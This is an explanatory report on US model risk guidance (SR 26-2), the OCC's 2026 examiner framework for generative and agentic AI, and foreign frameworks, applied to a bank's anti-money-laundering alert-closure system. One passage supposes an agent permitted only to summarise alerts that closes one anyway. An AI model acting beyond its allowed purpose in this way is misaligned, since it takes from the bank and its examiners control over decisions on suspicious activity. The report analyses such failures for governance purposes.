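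Internal auditors can sample closed actions rather than repeat every test. They can check whether the evidence supports each closure and whether anyone weakened a test after the repair first failed it.

A quiet period is poor evidence that a repair worked. Suppose that a fault of this kind occurs at random about once a year. The chance of three months without one, even if the repair did nothing, is

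e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%

and it takes three quiet years to bring that chance down to 5 percent. The validator should therefore cause the fault deliberately in a test system. Repairs that depend on people's habits are harder to test this way. The second line could close them provisionally and check them again after six months.

The bank should reopen the action if a later failure has the same cause, or if the same check should have caught it. If the currency field goes blank in October and the model closes the affected alerts, the bank should reopen the action on missing data instead of recording a new, apparently minor fault. A new laundering scheme that the model misses with complete data is a separate finding. The reopened action needs a more senior owner, and someone has to find out why the original test passed.

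### What SR 26-2 asks of US banks

Many of these changes fall under what US supervisors call model risk management. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new joint guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

The new guidance replaced both the general guidance that the Federal Reserve had used since 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). Anti-money-laundering models now come under the general guidance and no longer have a separate statement.

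The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they use many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking.

The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies state that failure to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this, saying that non-compliance "alone" won't do so. A footnote in the joint text clarifies that supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

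Under SR 26-2, a bank judges how closely to oversee a model by its materiality, which depends on what the bank uses the model for (its purpose) and how much the output affects the bank's decisions (its exposure). The agencies generally treat models that help meet regulatory requirements as riskier. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk, which includes its complexity, assumptions and input quality. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

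The invented bank's closure model would be material on both grounds, because it supports a legal duty to monitor customers and decides the outcome of three alerts in ten even in a normal month. Its materiality hardly changed on 1 March, but its inherent risk rose sharply because an important input had gone blank. A bank that rated its models once a year could have missed the increase.

The agencies define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". This definition fits a lending model better than a surveillance model, because missing a money launderer may cost the bank nothing until a regulator fines it. A bank that considered only its own losses would therefore underestimate the closure model's risk. The agencies' emphasis on regulatory purpose partly corrects for this.

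### Feeds, rules and agents outside the guidance

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. They also exclude generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI. The table applies these criteria to parts of a surveillance system. The answers are inferences from the text, because the agencies don't discuss these examples.

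| Part of the system | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning model that closes alerts | Yes | It uses statistics to produce a score |
| Rule that flags cash deposits above $10,000 | Probably not | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| Rule whose threshold comes from a statistical study | Unclear | Statistics may underpin its design |
| Data feed into a machine-learning model | Indirectly | The quality of inputs is part of the model's risk |
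| The same feed into fixed rules | Probably not | No model depends on it |
| Language-model agent that closes alerts | No | The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI |

The guidance covers the invented bank's blank field because the field affected a machine-learning model. It probably wouldn't cover the same fault if the field had fed only fixed rules. A US bank's model governance could therefore miss a fault like Metro Bank's, which kept transactions out of the system. The bank's data and technology controls might still catch the fault, but a model validator might never look at it.

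The gap is wider with an agent. Suppose the invented bank replaces its closure model with an agent that reads each alert and decides whether to close it. The decision and its possible consequences stay the same, but the software is no longer a model under SR 26-2. If the agent used a machine-learning score as an input, the guidance would cover the score but not the agent's decision based on it.

Using AI doesn't change a bank's legal duties. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), errors by an AI system that handles money-laundering alerts can still breach the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law. The agencies also expect banks to set controls for tools outside the guidance through their wider risk management. The law applies to smaller banks too, and the OCC acted against Community Federal Savings Bank, which is far below the $30 billion mark.

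The exclusions therefore leave a gap in one form of governance but don't reduce the bank's liability. The bank can close the gap itself by listing in its inventory every piece of software that can stop an alert from reaching a person, including data feeds and simple rules. It doesn't need to validate a cash threshold as thoroughly as a learned model, and a test payment just above the threshold may be enough. But each item needs an owner, a test and someone who approves changes.

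### Why the agencies left agents out

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". This reason has some merit. Detailed guidance might have pushed banks into tests that suit a credit model but are of little use for software whose answers vary from one run to the next. It might also have been out of date within months.

Fast change also gives banks a reason to want help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that the agencies had left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, advised banks to build their programmes "around the risk, not the footnote". This is good advice for a bank with its own experts, but less useful to one that relies on a supplier to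 explain the product.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, asked whether its guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* adds that she expected other risk-management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI in the meantime.

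In April the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Web searches found no sign that it had appeared by late November 2026. Two other documents are easy to confuse with it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asked for comments on its technology examinations and mentioned agentic AI. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the three agencies and the credit union supervisor proposed new guidance on suppliers, with comments due by 16 November. The regulators think banks have applied the current guidance too broadly, so the new version would let a bank match its checks more closely to each supplier's risk.

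Examiners began questioning banks about AI agents without waiting for the request. Reuters reported in October that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they put on agents, whether they could audit the agents' decisions and how they could shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), in the Khaleej Times). The report relied on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Harker argues that examiners already have some tools to check that these systems operate safely.

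### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. SR 26-2 and its OCC counterpart still apply to other models. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, but examiners can use it to decide what to look at.

The OCC bases the level of control more on what could happen if an agent failed or someone misused it than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach suits surveillance well, because the invented bank's failure was serious even though the error behind it was very simple.

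The framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Crowell & Moring's summary places the handling of money-laundering alerts in Tier 2 (high risk) and an agent that releases fraud holds in Tier 1 (critical). The difference probably reflects how hard each action is to reverse. A bank can reopen a closed alert, but once it releases a hold, the money can leave within minutes. However, the customer can also move money while an alert is closed, and reopening the alert resumes the inquiry without recovering that money.

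In describing Tier 2, the OCC also assumes human-on-the-loop control, in which someone actively monitors the system and can intervene in practice. If the invented bank gave its model's job to an agent and supervised the agent no better than it had supervised the model, the agent would fit Tier 2 poorly and might need Tier 1 controls. This is an inference, and the OCC tells examiners to use their judgement instead of treating the tiers as fixed.

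Part of the framework would change how a bank classifies incidents. The OCC suggests that a bank define an agent's purpose in testable terms. The bank may then treat any action outside that purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose an agent has permission only to summarise alerts but closes one, and an investigator later agrees with the closure. A review that counted only bad outcomes would ignore the event, although the agent could close a suspicious alert in the same way.

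The framework also affects revalidation. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that testing a system at one point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if a supplier or a new prompt can change its behaviour. A bank that uses an agent to handle alerts should therefore run each test case several times, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or searchable documents.

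The OCC's advice on failures resembles the review process in several ways. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* recommends keeping enough evidence to reconstruct an agent's important actions. It also advises banks to plan both for a system that stops and for one that keeps running but acts wrongly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's internal reports may cover incidents, remedies for customers, exceptions to controls and the results of checks.

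The framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

A weakness that an examiner finds may not lead to formal action. Since 2 November, the OCC and the FDIC have reserved a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for correction, for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring note that a possible future violation alone isn't enough. An examiner who found that nobody monitored an agent's closure rate might therefore have to show more than the lack of monitoring. But US law requires banks to have anti-money-laundering controls and test them independently, so a serious enough gap could itself be a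 violation. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw recent limits on examiners' enforcement powers. FedScoop reports that she was concerned about cyberattacks, but such limits could also delay the correction of a surveillance fault.

### Frameworks elsewhere

The US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. It adapts a general framework from NIST, the US standards agency, under which organisations should track AI incidents, respond to them and document their recovery. A bank could use the Treasury framework for an agent that SR 26-2 does not cover, but examiners cannot require it to.

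The UK's SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority expects of banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects a bank to restrict a model with serious faults and to escalate cases where staff use a model outside its approved limits. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rules that materially affect business decisions, even if those rules aren't models. A large set of monitoring scenarios could therefore come within a UK bank's model governance even though it would probably fall outside SR 26-2.

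Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes machine learning and covers methods based on judgement, so it is broader than the American one. Firms will have to monitor their models and escalate problems as part of managing each model from design to retirement.

Singapore's central bank published draft guidelines on AI risk for consultation in November 2025. The draft covers generative AI and agents and calls for an inventory, an assessment of each system's risk, and monitoring and control of changes after release. It would apply directly to an agent that closes alerts, but a broken feed into fixed rules would be more likely to get attention under the British or Canadian approach.

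A bank that operates in several of these countries could keep one inventory and use the widest definition on each point. Otherwise an agent might appear in its Singapore records but not its New York ones.
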